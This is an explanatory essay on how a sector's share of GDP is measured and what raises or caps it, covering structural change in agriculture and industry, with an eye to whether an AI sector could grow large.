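# How large a share of output one sector can take, and whether AI could take more

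## What does a sector's share of output measure?

A sector's output share is the fraction of a country's gross domestic product (GDP) produced in that sector. Economists use output shares to track how economies change as they grow richer. Farming once made up a large part of output in countries that are now rich, but it accounts for about 1 percent in the United States today. Manufacturing's share rose and then fell. Electricity, telecommunications, computing and software stayed at a few percent even as nearly every business came to depend on them. In *Growth and Structural Transformation*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013) call the movement of activity between agriculture, manufacturing and services "structural transformation".

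Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of whether a new sector could grow far beyond a few percent of output. Answering it requires first choosing a measure, because people often use "share of the economy" for ratios that can differ by a factor of thirty for a single sector.

### Value added and GDP

GDP is the market value of the goods and services that a country produces for final use in a given period, usually a year. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up the value added of every industry, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines as the price at which an industry sells its products minus the cost of the inputs it buys from other industries.

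Suppose an economy has one farm, one mill and one bakery. The farm buys no inputs and sells its wheat to the mill for $100. The mill sells flour to the bakery for $180, and the bakery sells bread to households for $400.

| | Sales | Bought from others | Value added | Output share | Sales relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $100 | $0 | $100 | 25% | 25% |
| Mill | $180 | $100 | $80 | 20% | 45% |
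| Bakery | $400 | $180 | $220 | 55% | 100% |
| Total | $680 | $280 | $400 | 100% | 170% |

Households buy $400 of bread, and value added also sums to $400. Sales sum to $680, because that total includes the wheat three times (as wheat, in the flour and in the bread) and the miller's work twice. The sales total also depends on who owns what. If the bakery buys the mill, no one sells flour any more and total sales drop to $500, though the country bakes the same bread and value added is still $400.

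The same $400 is also somebody's income. BEA divides an industry's value added into employee pay, taxes on production less subsidies, and gross operating surplus, which remains for the owners. The bakery's $220 might consist of $140 in pay, $10 in taxes and $70 in surplus.

### Four ratios for one sector

A sector's share of output is its value added divided by GDP. People often substitute the sector's sales or investment relative to GDP, or its share of employment.

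The relative size of US manufacturing in 2023 depends on the measure used. Its value added was $2,840 billion out of a GDP of $27,812 billion, an output share of 10.2 percent, according to the *Gross Domestic Product* series in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Factory sales were roughly a quarter of GDP, and factories held about one payroll job in twelve. Investment in new factory buildings was $202 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment* series.

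Sales are also misleading because they change with the price of a sector's inputs. US utilities' sales fell 19 percent, from an annual rate of $745 billion in the third quarter of 2022 to $607 billion in the second quarter of 2023, according to FRED's *Gross Output by Industry*. Their value added barely changed over the same period, going from $465 billion to $463 billion, according to FRED's *Value Added by Industry*. This is probably because of fuel prices. When gas gets more expensive, a power company charges more and passes the extra money on to its suppliers. In the first quarter of 2026, utilities' sales equalled 2.2 percent of GDP and their value added 1.5 percent, using the GDP figure in ALFRED's *Value Added by Gross Domestic Product*. Comparing a company's revenue with GDP has the same problem, because revenue is sales.

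Value added and gross output, BEA's term for sales, can also grow at different rates. According to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), the value added of private goods producers rose at an annual rate of 4.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026 after adjusting for price changes, while their gross output rose by less than 0.1 percent.

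Investment relative to GDP is the usual measure of railway booms and data centres. It counts what a sector spends on new buildings and equipment, but most of the value added in building a factory belongs to builders and their suppliers. US spending on factory buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $202 billion in 2023, or from 0.3 to 0.7 percent of GDP, while manufacturing's share of output was just over 10 percent in both years. A sector's output share may rise after a building boom, but it may not if the new capacity stands idle or its product becomes cheap.

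The employment share counts workers, so it is lower than the output share in sectors where value added per worker is above average. None of the four ratios measures how much people depend on a sector. The Roosevelt Institute's *Against Manufacturing Doomerism* (2026) quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews, who pointed out in 2024 that under 1 percent of Americans work in making cars or car parts, while over 90 percent of households have a car.

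### Current prices and constant prices

A share at current prices values each year's output at that year's prices. A share at constant prices values every year's output at the prices of one chosen year, so it changes only when quantities do. The two shares can move in opposite directions, as they have for computers.

The table below follows US computer and electronics manufacturing from 1997 to 2024. The industry's value added and volume come from two FRED series, *Gross Domestic Product* and *Chain-Type Quantity Index for Real GDP*. Economy-wide volume comes from *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, a copy of the official series on DBnomics, a free statistical database.

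| | 1997 | 2024 | 2024 as a multiple of 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector value added, current prices | $195 billion | $300 billion | 1.53 |
| GDP, current prices | $8,578 billion | $29,298 billion | 3.42 |
| Output share, current prices | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.45 |
| Sector volume (2017 = 100) | 8.9 | 115.4 | 13.0 |
| GDP volume (2017 prices) | $12,370 billion | $23,358 billion | 1.89 |

The sector's volume grew thirteenfold and its share of GDP more than halved. The arithmetic behind this is simple. An output share is price times quantity for the sector, divided by price times quantity for the economy, so:

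change in share = (sector volume growth ÷ GDP volume growth) × change in relative price

Here the first term is 13.0 ÷ 1.89, or about 6.9. For the share to end at 0.45 times its starting level, the relative price must have fallen to about 0.065 times its starting level, which means the product became more than 90 percent cheaper compared with everything else. Whether a price fall that large shrinks a sector's share depends on how much more people buy in response, which cannot be determined from the accounts.

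At constant 2017 prices, the sector's share of GDP instead rises from about 0.2 percent in 1997 to 1.2 percent in 2024. At 1997 prices, when computers were more expensive, the 2024 share would be roughly 15 percent. A constant-price share over several decades therefore depends partly on the choice of base year. BEA links its volume series year by year to limit this problem, but linked series do not add up exactly across industries, so these figures are rough.

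The two measures also differ for manufacturing as a whole. AMT, a trade association for makers of manufacturing technology, cites a 2017 paper by YiLi Chien and Paul Morris of the St. Louis Fed, who found that the sector's share of real GDP had stayed between 11.3 and 13.6 percent since the 1940s. Its share at current prices fell almost in a straight line. The quantity of goods Americans manufactured grew about as fast as the whole economy's output, but those goods made up a shrinking share of what Americans spent and earned.

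The current-price share is the better measure of how much of an economy one sector can take, and "output share" means that measure unless the text specifies otherwise. It tracks income and avoids a difficult judgement about quality. The thirteenfold rise in computer volume, for example, depends on decisions about how much "more computer" a faster machine is. AI makes that judgement even harder. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000 percent a year. The second figure depends on treating gains on benchmark tests as gains in output, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link from benchmarks to economic value is uncertain.

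### Where one sector ends and another begins

Statisticians sort businesses into industries by their main activity, and work that a business does for itself is counted in that business's industry. Suppose the mill in the example spends $10 of its $80 on electricity from a power company that buys no inputs. The mill's value added is then $70 and the power company's is $10. If the mill instead generates the same amount of power from a stream, its value added goes back to $80 and the electricity sector disappears from the accounts, even though the mill uses as much power as before.

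Likewise, when a bank's programmers write software for the bank, their work adds to the output of finance. In FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, software that US businesses wrote for their own use came to $97 billion in 2024, about 0.3 percent of GDP. National accounts record such software as investment, although no one sells it. The French statistical office INSEE estimates its value from what firms spend on the staff who write it, and INSEE's 2020 benchmark revision added spending on the outside consultants who help them.

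Boundaries also move when the rules change. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics, treats data that a business gathers for itself as an asset. When BEA tested this in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, the redefinition alone raised measured US economic growth slightly, by 0.07 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2024.

The tables of value added by industry have no single row for "technology." DBnomics' *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* lists computer hardware under manufacturing, packaged software under publishing and custom programming under professional services. The official information sector was 5.6 percent of GDP in late 2025, according to FRED's *Value Added by Industry*, but it excludes hardware and custom programming and includes film studios and broadcasters. A share for "tech"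 therefore means little unless its author lists the industries it includes.

An AI sector, meaning the building and running of AI models together with the computing services they run on, is also spread over many industries. Korinek and McKelvey propose accounts that would bring these activities together. They also note that most AI production is an intermediate good, an input to other businesses, and so nets out of final GDP. The sector can still have a positive share of output, just as the mill has a 20 percent share even though it sells only an intermediate good.

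Smaller inconsistencies matter when comparing sources. The US Census Bureau's measure of "value added" includes the services that a business purchases, which BEA subtracts, as BEA explains. According to a World Bank note on Our World in Data, countries' accounts usually value a sector's output before taxes on products but value GDP at the prices purchasers pay, so sector shares can sum to a little less than 100 percent.

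### A sector's share and a factor's share

GDP can also be divided by who receives the income: workers, owners of capital or owners of land. Each sector's value added can be divided into these factor shares. US manufacturing paid $1,069 billion in wages and salaries in 2023, according to FRED's *Wages and salaries* series. This pay, which excludes benefits, was 38 percent of the sector's value added. In farming, forestry and fishing, employee pay was 12.1 percent of sales in 2025 and value added was 39.3 percent, according to DBnomics' *Shares of Gross Output by Industry*, so employees received about 31 percent of value added. The true labour share in farming is higher, because what owner-farmers earn from their own work is counted as surplus, along with the return on their land.

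An economy's labour share is the average of its sectors' labour shares, weighted by their shares of output. In the bread economy, suppose the farm pays $40 in wages and the mill pays $30, in addition to the bakery's $140. Workers then receive $210 of the $400 in output, or 52.5 percent.

Now suppose software takes over $60 worth of the bakery's paid work and the price of bread doesn't change. If the bakery already owns the software, its value added is still $220 and its output share is still 55 percent. The $60 moves from pay to profit. If the bakery instead rents the software for $60 from an AI company with no staff and no suppliers, the bakery's value added falls to $160 and a new AI sector makes up 15 percent of GDP. The labour share drops to 37.5 percent in both cases. Automation could thus move a great deal of income from workers to owners while the AI sector's output share stayed small,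 so the two need separate forecasts.

In accounting terms, a sector's share can be as high as 100 percent of GDP, and the bakery's is 55 percent. But the shares of real sectors have levelled off or fallen. Here, a sector's ceiling means the highest share it was observed to reach before that happened. The questions to answer are which sectors reached ceilings, at what level and in which countries, and whether the forces that stopped their shares from rising would also act on AI.

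## What makes a sector's share rise or fall?

When a sector's product gets cheaper, its share of output can rise or fall, depending on whether the extra sales make up for the lower price. Higher incomes, building booms and foreign customers also move shares, sometimes in the opposite direction to prices.

### The price effect

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a measure of how strongly buyers respond to prices. If a product's price falls by 1 percent compared with everything else, the quantity people buy rises by about σ percent compared with everything else. Multiplying price by quantity gives a formula for shares:

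change in the ratio of two sectors' shares = (change in their relative price)^(1 − σ)

Both changes are multiples, so if a product's relative price falls to a tenth of its old level, the change is 0.1. Ngai and Pissarides (2004) derive this formula for an economy with any number of sectors in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*. They assume that σ is the same for every pair of products and that, at unchanged prices, spending on each product grows in proportion to income.

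Take a sector with 2 percent of output whose product becomes ten times cheaper. The rest of the economy has 98 percent, so the ratio of the shares starts at 2 ÷ 98, or 0.0204. If σ is 0.3, the ratio shrinks to 0.1^0.7, or about a fifth, of its old value, which is 0.0041. The sector's share is then 0.4 percent. Other values of σ give very different results:

| σ | Quantity bought, compared with everything else | Share after the price fall |
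|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 2 times as much | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 4 times as much | 0.8% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 2% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 6% |

With σ at zero, buyers want things in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so the whole price cut shows up as a smaller share. In all the other rows, people buy more of the product, but its share grows only if the quantity rises more than tenfold. After a second tenfold price cut, the share would be 17 percent with σ at 1.5 and under 0.1 percent with σ at 0.3.

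The value of σ depends on how broadly one defines the sector. Buyers switch easily between two brands of steel and much less easily between food and housing. An estimate for services as a whole is therefore a poor guide to σ for a single new product.

Relative prices change mostly because productivity grows faster in some sectors than in others. In Ngai and Pissarides's model, all sectors pay the same wages and return on capital, so if one sector's productivity grows 2 percentage points a year faster than another's, its relative price falls by 2 percent a year. With σ at 0.3, the faster-growing sector's share then shrinks by 1.4 percent a year relative to the other's, and the ratio of the two shares halves in about 50 years.

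Capital accumulation may also change sectors' shares. As a country accumulates capital, capital becomes cheaper relative to labour, which lowers the relative prices of products from sectors that use a lot of it. In *Sectoral Technology and Structural Transformation*, Herrendorf, Herrington and Valentinyi (2015) estimated differences in technology between US agriculture, manufacturing and services after the Second World War. They found that, among these differences, uneven technical progress was the dominant force and the others hardly mattered. They caution that the United States was already fairly rich by then and had a small farm sector, so the result may not hold for poorer countries.

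The price effect alone can make a sector's share rise and then fall. If σ is below one, a sector gains share while its productivity grows more slowly than the average of all sectors, weighted by spending. Suppose productivity grows 3 percent a year in farming, 2 percent in manufacturing and 1 percent in services. When farming takes 70 percent of spending and the other two take 15 percent each, the average is 2.55 percent and manufacturing's share rises. When farming takes 10 percent and services take 60 percent, the average is 1.5 percent and manufacturing's share falls, although its productivity still grows 2 percent a year.

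### Cost disease

When a sector's productivity hardly improves, its prices rise relative to those of other sectors, which tends to raise its share of output. The American economist William Baumol made this argument in 1967, and people now call the effect "cost disease".

Suppose a factory worker makes ten toys an hour, a music teacher gives one lesson an hour, and both earn $20 an hour. Toys cost $2 and a lesson costs $20. A family that buys ten toys and one lesson spends half of that money on the lesson. Factory productivity then doubles, and so does the factory wage. The music school has to pay $40 as well, or its teachers will leave for the factory. Toys still cost $2, but a lesson now costs $40, so if the family buys the same things, two thirds of the money goes to the lesson. The family can afford this because its own pay has doubled too. Lessons now take a larger share of spending,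 although the teacher works as before and nobody takes more lessons.

The example depends on the family buying toys and lessons in fixed proportions. If the family had switched heavily to toys, the share of lessons would have fallen. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus tested whether real buyers behave like the family, using data on US industries between 1948 and 2001. He compared each industry's productivity growth with changes in its price, real output and employment. If Baumol was right, prices should have risen most in the industries where productivity grew least.

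Industries with stagnant technology clearly had rising relative prices. Their real output also fell compared with that of other industries, so buyers did purchase relatively less of what became more expensive, and assuming that they buy in fixed proportions is too strong. Hours and employment tended to grow more slowly in industries with fast productivity growth, but only outside manufacturing. One possible reason is that buyers switch more readily between manufactured goods, including foreign ones, than between other products.

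Baumol also concluded that the whole economy's growth would slow towards zero as workers moved into stagnant sectors. Ngai and Pissarides disagree. They add capital, which Baumol left out of his model, and find that the economy can grow at a steady rate while workers keep moving. Either way, when stagnant sectors gain share, other sectors lose it. A sector that improves very quickly has to compete for its share of GDP with schools and hospitals, whose costs rise because it and similar sectors improve.

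### The income effect

People also spend their money differently as they get richer, even if no price changes. Engel's law is the finding that the share of spending that goes to food falls as income rises. *Structural change and the Kaldor facts in a growth model* (Boppart, 2013) notes that economists regard it as one of their most robust regularities. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) analyses household surveys in which food accounts for 52 percent of spending in India and 12 percent in the United States.

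The income elasticity is the percentage change in spending on a product when income rises by 1 percent and prices stay the same. If the elasticity is below one, the product's share falls as people get richer, and if it is above one, the share rises. Suppose a household with an income of $40,000 spends $16,000, or 40 percent, on food. If its income elasticity for food is 0.5 and its income doubles to $80,000, its food spending rises by a factor of 2^0.5, to about $22,600, which is 28 percent of the new income.

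Rising incomes increase a small sector's share slowly. If a sector has 2 percent of spending and an income elasticity of 1.5, incomes must rise 25-fold for its share to reach 10 percent, which would take about 160 years at 2 percent growth a year.

A good's income elasticity also depends on who is buying it, because elasticities must average one across everything a person buys. When people in a poor country spend most of their budget on food, whose elasticity is well below one, almost everything else will have an elasticity above one. Comin and colleagues estimate that in 2000 manufactured goods were a luxury in Tanzania, with an income elasticity of 1.15, and a necessity in the Netherlands, with an elasticity of 0.95, even though they assume the same preferences in both countries.

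This produces another kind of peak. At constant prices, manufacturing gains share from farming and loses share to services, so its share rises only while farming is large enough for the gains to exceed the losses. In the cross-country estimates, that holds as long as farming's share is more than about 17 percent of services' share. With the estimates from US households, the threshold is about 80 percent. Both sets of estimates imply a peak, but at very different stages of development, so the theory explains why the peak happens much better than it predicts when.

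### How large is each effect?

Early models relied on either income effects or price effects, but not both. *Beyond Balanced Growth* (Kongsamut, Rebelo and Xie, 1997) explained the move out of farming by income elasticities, and showed that faster technical progress in agriculture was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In models of this type, households need a minimum amount of food and spend the rest of their budget in fixed proportions. As people get rich, the minimum becomes a trivial part of their budget and the income effect fades. The model also requires constant relative prices. Ngai and Pissarides instead let relative prices change and left out the income effect.

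Neither fits the postwar United States well. According to Boppart, goods' share of consumer spending fell by about 1 percent a year, from 60 percent in 1946 to 34 percent in 2011. Goods became 1.6 percent a year cheaper relative to services. If only prices mattered and σ were constant, Americans would have bought more goods for each unit of services. They bought fewer, so rising incomes must have shifted their spending towards services.

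Boppart measured the income effect by comparing richer and poorer households in the same quarter, when they faced roughly the same prices. He used 441,779 quarterly spending reports from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. A household that has just bought a car looks rich that quarter and also seems to spend a lot on goods, so he used households' income to predict their normal spending. This gave an income elasticity of 0.78 for goods. He then set σ so that prices accounted for the rest of the decline in goods' share, which implied a σ of about 0.6 in the long run. His price effect would therefore include anything else that moved spending towards services. On these figures, prices caused 44 percent of the shift in 1946 and 53 percent in 2011.

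Comin and colleagues allowed the income effect to persist at any level of income, and they treated agriculture, manufacturing and services separately. They fitted their model to US household data for 1999 to 2010 and to data for 39 countries since the late 1940s. For the average country, income effects accounted for over 73 percent of the shifts in employment that the model attributes to changes within countries. Prices explained 2 percent of the shift between agriculture and manufacturing and 27 percent of the shift between manufacturing and services.

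Comin and colleagues find a bigger role for income than Boppart does, for two reasons. First, Boppart merges farming and manufacturing into "goods", which hides the shift between them, and that shift is mostly due to income. Second, buyers in his model respond less and less to price as the economy grows, which automatically attributes more of the change to prices. When Comin and colleagues created artificial data from their own model and fitted both models to it, prices appeared four times as important in Boppart's type of model as in their own. The split between income and price effects thus depends a good deal on the equation an economist chooses before looking at the data.

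Whether income or price effects matter more also depends on whether one measures final spending or value added. When a family buys a shirt for $40, statistics on final spending record $40 of goods, but much of the value added comes from shipping and shops, which are services. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2009), in *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, found that income effects dominated in postwar US data when they used final spending. When they used value added, price effects dominated and a σ of zero fitted well. Output shares are shares of value added, so the second result matters more for ceilings. But Comin and colleagues also repeated their work with value added and got much the same answer as before, so the disagreement remains. Alder, Boppart and Mueller, in *A Theory of Structural Change That Can Fit the Data*, point out that researchers also disagree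 on whether unchanging tastes can account for the pattern.

| Study | Data | σ | Income elasticities | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boppart | US consumer spending | about 0.6 (long run) | goods 0.78 | roughly equal |
| Comin and colleagues | US households | 0.26 | food 0.37, manufactures 0.83, services 1.20 | not separated |
| Comin and colleagues | 39 countries | 0.57 | agriculture 0.56, manufactures 1.03, services 1.14 | income |
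| Herrendorf and colleagues | US value added | about 0 | not given | price |

There is much more agreement about σ. Every estimate in the table is below one, as are the earlier ones Boppart collected, which range from 0.44 to 0.81. The exact value is uncertain (Comin and colleagues' 95 percent interval for the 39 countries is 0.32 to 0.69), but it is clear that a broad sector loses share when it gets cheaper relative to the others.

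### Investment

Consumption is only part of GDP. Countries also invest in buildings, machines and vehicles, and this spending draws on a different mix of sectors. García-Santana, Pijoan-Mas and Villacorta (2019), in *Investment Demand and Structural Change*, traced both kinds of spending to the industries that did the work, using data for 40 countries from 1995 to 2011. Industry, which in their study includes mining, construction and utilities, supplied 55 percent of the domestic value added in investment goods but only 15 percent in consumption goods.

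Suppose a country raises investment from 20 to 40 percent of its GDP. Ignoring trade, industry's share of GDP goes from 23 to 31 percent, even though its share of consumption and its share of investment stay the same. The increase disappears if investment falls back, as it usually does. In García-Santana and colleagues' data for 48 countries, the investment rate rises by about 20 percentage points as countries develop and then declines, peaking at a similar income level to industry's share. In their model, this rise and decline in investment accounts for half of industry's rise and half of its fall, and price and income effects account for the rest.

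The same thing can happen on a smaller scale when a country builds a single network. If the network costs 20 percent of one year's GDP and takes ten years to build, the builders and their suppliers receive 2 percent of GDP a year during construction. If 5 percent of the finished network then wears out each year, replacement takes only 1 percent of GDP a year. The builders' and suppliers' share halves, even though more people than ever may be using the network.

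### Trade

A country can also produce more of something than it buys. If its own households and firms buy manufactures worth 15 percent of GDP in value added, and net exports add another 10 percent, manufacturing's share is 25 percent.

Trade changes the price effect as well. Buyers can switch between Korean and Japanese steel much more easily than between steel and haircuts, so σ between producers in different countries is probably well above one. If a country's factories improve faster than its rivals', manufacturing's share can therefore rise while prices fall, then drop again when the rivals catch up. García-Santana and colleagues report that the model of specialisation and trade in Uy, Yi and Zhang (2014) produced a peak in manufacturing but didn't reproduce the decline when applied to Korea.

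One country's net exports are another's net imports, so trade can change a sector's share of world output only through its effects on prices and incomes.

### Saturation

A sector's share can fall once people have as much of its product as they want. Spending on a new product grows quickly while more households buy it each year, but this source of growth ends when every household has it. Suppose every household pays for a service that costs 1 percent of the average income, and neither the price nor the amount they use changes. If incomes grow 2 percent a year, the service takes 0.5 percent of the average income 35 years later.

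Saturation is hard to see in the figures for broad sectors. Comin and colleagues compared households above and below the median income and found that the estimated tilt towards services was about as strong in both groups. This is probably because broad sectors keep gaining new products. A household that already buys all the haircuts it wants may start paying for streaming or physiotherapy. A sector that sells one thing lacks this protection against saturation, unless people keep finding new uses for it.

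Saturation also means that σ can change as the price falls. A price cut brings in many new buyers when a product is expensive, because most people who want it can't afford it, but the same cut brings in few when the product is already cheap. Take the sector with a 2 percent share again. If σ is 1.5 during the first tenfold price cut and 0.3 during the second, the share rises to 6 percent and then falls to 1.3 percent. So a sector's share can rise and then fall even if its price declines steadily.

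### Slowing a rise and reversing it

For a small sector, the price and income effects combine roughly as follows:

yearly change in share = (1 − σ) × change in relative price + (income elasticity − 1) × income growth

Suppose a product's relative price falls by 20 percent a year, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.6, the income elasticity is 1.5 and incomes grow by 2 percent a year. The income effect raises the sector's share by 1 percent a year and the price effect lowers it by about 9 percent, so the share halves in under nine years. To keep the share steady, the income elasticity would have to be about 5.5, whereas Comin and colleagues' highest estimate for a broad sector is 1.29, for services in Tanzania. Income effects can dominate in studies of broad sectors partly because relative prices move slowly, by 1.6 percent a year for US goods and services, for example, but σ matters far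 more for products whose prices collapse.

Some limits can only slow a sector's rise. An income elasticity above one must move toward one as the sector takes up nearly all spending, because elasticities weighted by spending have to average one. If a sector with half of all spending has an elasticity of 1.5, everything else must average 0.5. The gains also shrink eventually when σ is above one. With σ at 1.5, successive tenfold price cuts raise the share of the sector in the example from 2 percent to 6, 17, 39 and 67 percent, and further cuts add less and less. Neither limit makes the share fall. Cost disease doesn't shrink a stagnant sector's share either, as long as buyers don't find a good substitute.

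A rising share starts to fall only when another force outweighs those pushing it up. A falling relative price will reverse the rise if σ is below one, and so will an income elasticity that drops below one as the country gets richer. The end of a building boom, the loss of export markets or saturation can also reverse it. These forces may be present for a long time before the share peaks. Suppose a product's price halves every year while the number of customers doubles and each customer uses 20 percent more. Spending on it grows by 20 percent a year. Once the number of customers stops growing, the same price cuts and growth in use per customer make spending fall by 40 percent a year.

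## Why did agriculture and manufacturing lose their leading shares?

Agriculture and manufacturing have each had a far larger share of output than electricity, telecommunications or computing ever had. Both lost most of that share even though they produced more than before. Farming's share has fallen for as long as economic historians have estimates of it, with one long interruption. Industry's share of workers rose, stayed high for decades and then fell.

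### Farming's share since 1381

English records go back unusually far. Returns from the 1381 poll tax list many people's occupations, and manor accounts record harvests and livestock. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) gives shares for England until 1700 and for Great Britain and the United Kingdom after that. *Accounting for Structural Change* (Dennis and İşcan 2007) gives American figures since 1800, and the US Department of Agriculture has compiled its own for the twentieth century.

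| Agriculture's share | Output | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1381 | 45.5% | 57.2% |
| England, 1522 | 39.7% | 58.1% |
| England and Britain, 1700 | 26.7% | 38.9% |
| Britain, 1759 | 29.7% | 36.8% |
| Britain, 1801 | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| Britain, 1841 | 22.1% | 23.5% |
| United Kingdom, 1911 | – | 11.8% |
| United Kingdom, 2005 | – | 1.4% |
| United States, 1800 | – | 75% |
| United States, 1840 | 40% | – |
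| United States, 1900 | – | 41% |
| United States, 1930 | 7.7% | 21.5% |
| United States, 1970 | 2.3% | 4% |
| United States, 2000 | about 1% | 1.9% |

Agriculture's share of output started high and fell without first rising to a plateau, so its ceiling is just the highest figure near the start of each country's series. Farming made up 85.6 percent of English output in 1086, according to an estimate from William the Conqueror's Domesday survey, but Broadberry thinks that figure includes a lot of building, cloth-making and trade. The one long interruption to the decline came in eighteenth-century Britain, when farming's share rose by almost 5 percentage points.

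Farming's share of output was usually below its share of workers, because a farm worker produced less value than the average worker. In the United States in 1930, value added per farm worker was a little over a third of the national average.

The early figures are rough and disputed. In *Growth or stagnation?*, Clark argues that English farm output grew much less between 1200 and 1800 than Broadberry and his co-authors believe. He tests this partly by asking whether the harvest of 1300 provided enough work for the whole labour force. If he is right, medieval farming was probably a larger share of the economy than the table suggests.

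Clark also thinks that workers began to leave farming only in the late eighteenth century, and he puts its share of the labour force at 42 percent in 1817. Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011), in *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain*, reply that this figure covers only men and includes miners. They put the share for both sexes, without mining, at about 31 percent. The two sides agree closely on the shares in 1381 and the 1860s, so they disagree about when workers left farming much more than about how many left.

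### Limited demand for food

Farming's share fell mainly because people spend a smaller part of their income on food as they get richer (Engel's law). Suppose every worker needs the same amount of food and the country neither imports nor exports any. If farmers become twice as productive and nobody eats more, half of them have to find other work. When 75 percent of workers farm, as in the United States in 1800, each feeds 1.3 workers, including himself. When 21.5 percent farm, each feeds about 5, and when 1.9 percent farm, each feeds more than 50.

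For a long time, food did not get cheaper. Broadberry and his co-authors estimated the output of each part of the British economy by both volume and value. In the table below, the last column is the change in a sector's share divided by the change in its volume relative to the whole economy's.

| Britain, 1700 to 1851 | Volume in 1851 (1700 = 1) | Output share in 1700 | Output share in 1851 | Relative price in 1851 (1700 = 1) |
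|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 3.4 | 26.0% | 19.7% | 1.6 |
| Industry | 12.1 | 39.7% | 38.4% | 0.6 |
| Services | 7.8 | 34.3% | 41.9% | 1.1 |
| Whole economy | 7.2 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Farm output more than tripled while the whole economy's output grew sevenfold. If relative prices had stayed the same, farming's share of output would have fallen from 26 percent to about 12. It was still 19.7 percent in 1851 because farm products had become about 60 percent more expensive relative to everything else. Until 1801, their relative price rose enough to increase farming's share. The number of farm workers grew by about half over the whole period, even though their share of the labour force fell.

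American farm prices also rose relative to other prices from about 1820 to about 1918. Dennis and İşcan attribute this to faster productivity growth outside farming throughout the nineteenth century. Because food and other goods are complements, higher food prices raised farming's share and kept workers in farming. In the 1930s, farm productivity began to grow faster than productivity elsewhere. Between 1946 and 2000, farm prices fell 1.6 percent a year relative to other prices, or almost 60 percent in total.

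Dennis and İşcan used a model to estimate how much of the move out of farming each cause could explain. They first left out Engel's law and let only relative productivity and investment vary. In that version, about 2 percent of American workers left farming over the twentieth century, compared with about 30 percent in reality. They calculated that farm productivity would have had to grow 2 percentage points a year faster than productivity elsewhere to come close to the actual decline in farm employment. Even between 1948 and 2000, the best period for farming, the gap was about 0.7 points.

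Once Dennis and Iscan assumed that everyone needs a minimum amount of food whatever it costs, their model followed the real figures closely. In *Engel versus Baumol* (2009), the published version of the study, they conclude that limited demand for food explains almost all of the shift out of agriculture until the 1950s, and that relative productivity became a key cause afterwards.

The weak point is the minimum food requirement, which nobody can observe. In the version of the model that fits best, it falls gradually from 95 percent of the food people ate in 1800 to 90 percent by 1950. Dennis and İşcan admit that tiny changes in this ratio change the results a lot, and when they held the minimum itself fixed, the model moved far too many workers out of farming by 1900. So the "almost all" result depends partly on a number they picked because it fits. But there is separate evidence that Americans'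 appetite for food was limited. Farm output divided by the number of all American workers, not just farmers, was practically flat from 1800 to about 1950, and the calories available per person hardly changed between 1910 and 1965. The direction of the price effect doesn't depend on the minimum. When food is getting more expensive and buyers treat it as a complement to other goods, price changes can't shrink farming's share.

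Dennis and İşcan found that a change of labels for goods once made at home on farms explains little of agriculture's decline. Nineteenth-century farm families made and repaired many things that specialised firms make now, so some work once counted as farm work is now counted as factory work.

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2011), in *Structural Change Out of Agriculture*, examined whether better farm technology pushed workers off the land or better industrial technology pulled them into factories in 12 industrialised countries. The pull was stronger until 1920 and the push after 1960. That roughly fits the timing in the United States, where farm productivity lagged until the 1930s.

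### Food from abroad

A country that imports food can move workers out of farming before its own farmers are productive enough to feed everyone. Teignier, in *The Role of Trade in Structural Transformation*, simulated the nineteenth-century British economy with and without trade and found that farm imports were crucial to Britain's early move out of agriculture. Imports mattered less in South Korea, partly because the government protected its farmers. The share of South Korean workers in farming still fell from about 65 percent in 1960 to around 5 percent, a decline that took the United States about 150 years.

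British grain imports grew fastest after 1846, when Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had protected British grain farmers. Wheat imports rose about ninefold by 1899. *The Distributional Consequences of Trade* (Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg, 2024) traced the effects through more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales. Parishes with good wheat land lost people, farm jobs and property value compared with parishes where wheat grew poorly.

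Imports explain why British farming shrank so early. In 1871 farming employed 22 percent of British workers and half of American workers. But imports can't explain why farming shrank almost everywhere, because one country's imports are another's exports. American farmers supplied part of the grain that displaced British farmers, yet by 1930 farming's share of American workers had also fallen to about 22 percent.

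### Industry's rise and fall

Few long data series cover manufacturing alone, so historians often use "industry", which also includes mining, construction and utilities. Broadberry's figures below give industry's share of workers in three countries for selected years only, so the true peaks may lie between those years.

| Industry's share of workers | United Kingdom | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
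| 1870–71 | 42.4% | 24.8% | 29.1% |
| 1910–13 | 44.1% | 31.8% | 37.9% |
| 1920–25 | 46.5% | 33.2% | 40.1% |
| 1950 | 46.5% | 32.9% | 42.1% |
| 1973 | 41.8% | 28.9% | 47.3% |
| 1990 | 28.5% | 21.8% | 39.7% |
| 2005 | 18.4% | 16.7% | 25.5% |

Industry employed between 42 and 47 percent of British workers for about a century, and its share in Germany was still rising when Britain's had begun to fall. American industry never employed much more than a third of workers. Between 1920 and 1950, farming's share of American workers fell by 15 percentage points and services gained about as much, while industry's share didn't move. Yet in 1950, output per worker in American industry was more than twice that in British industry. The peak share depends on a country's history, and a productive industry doesn't necessarily employ a large share of workers.

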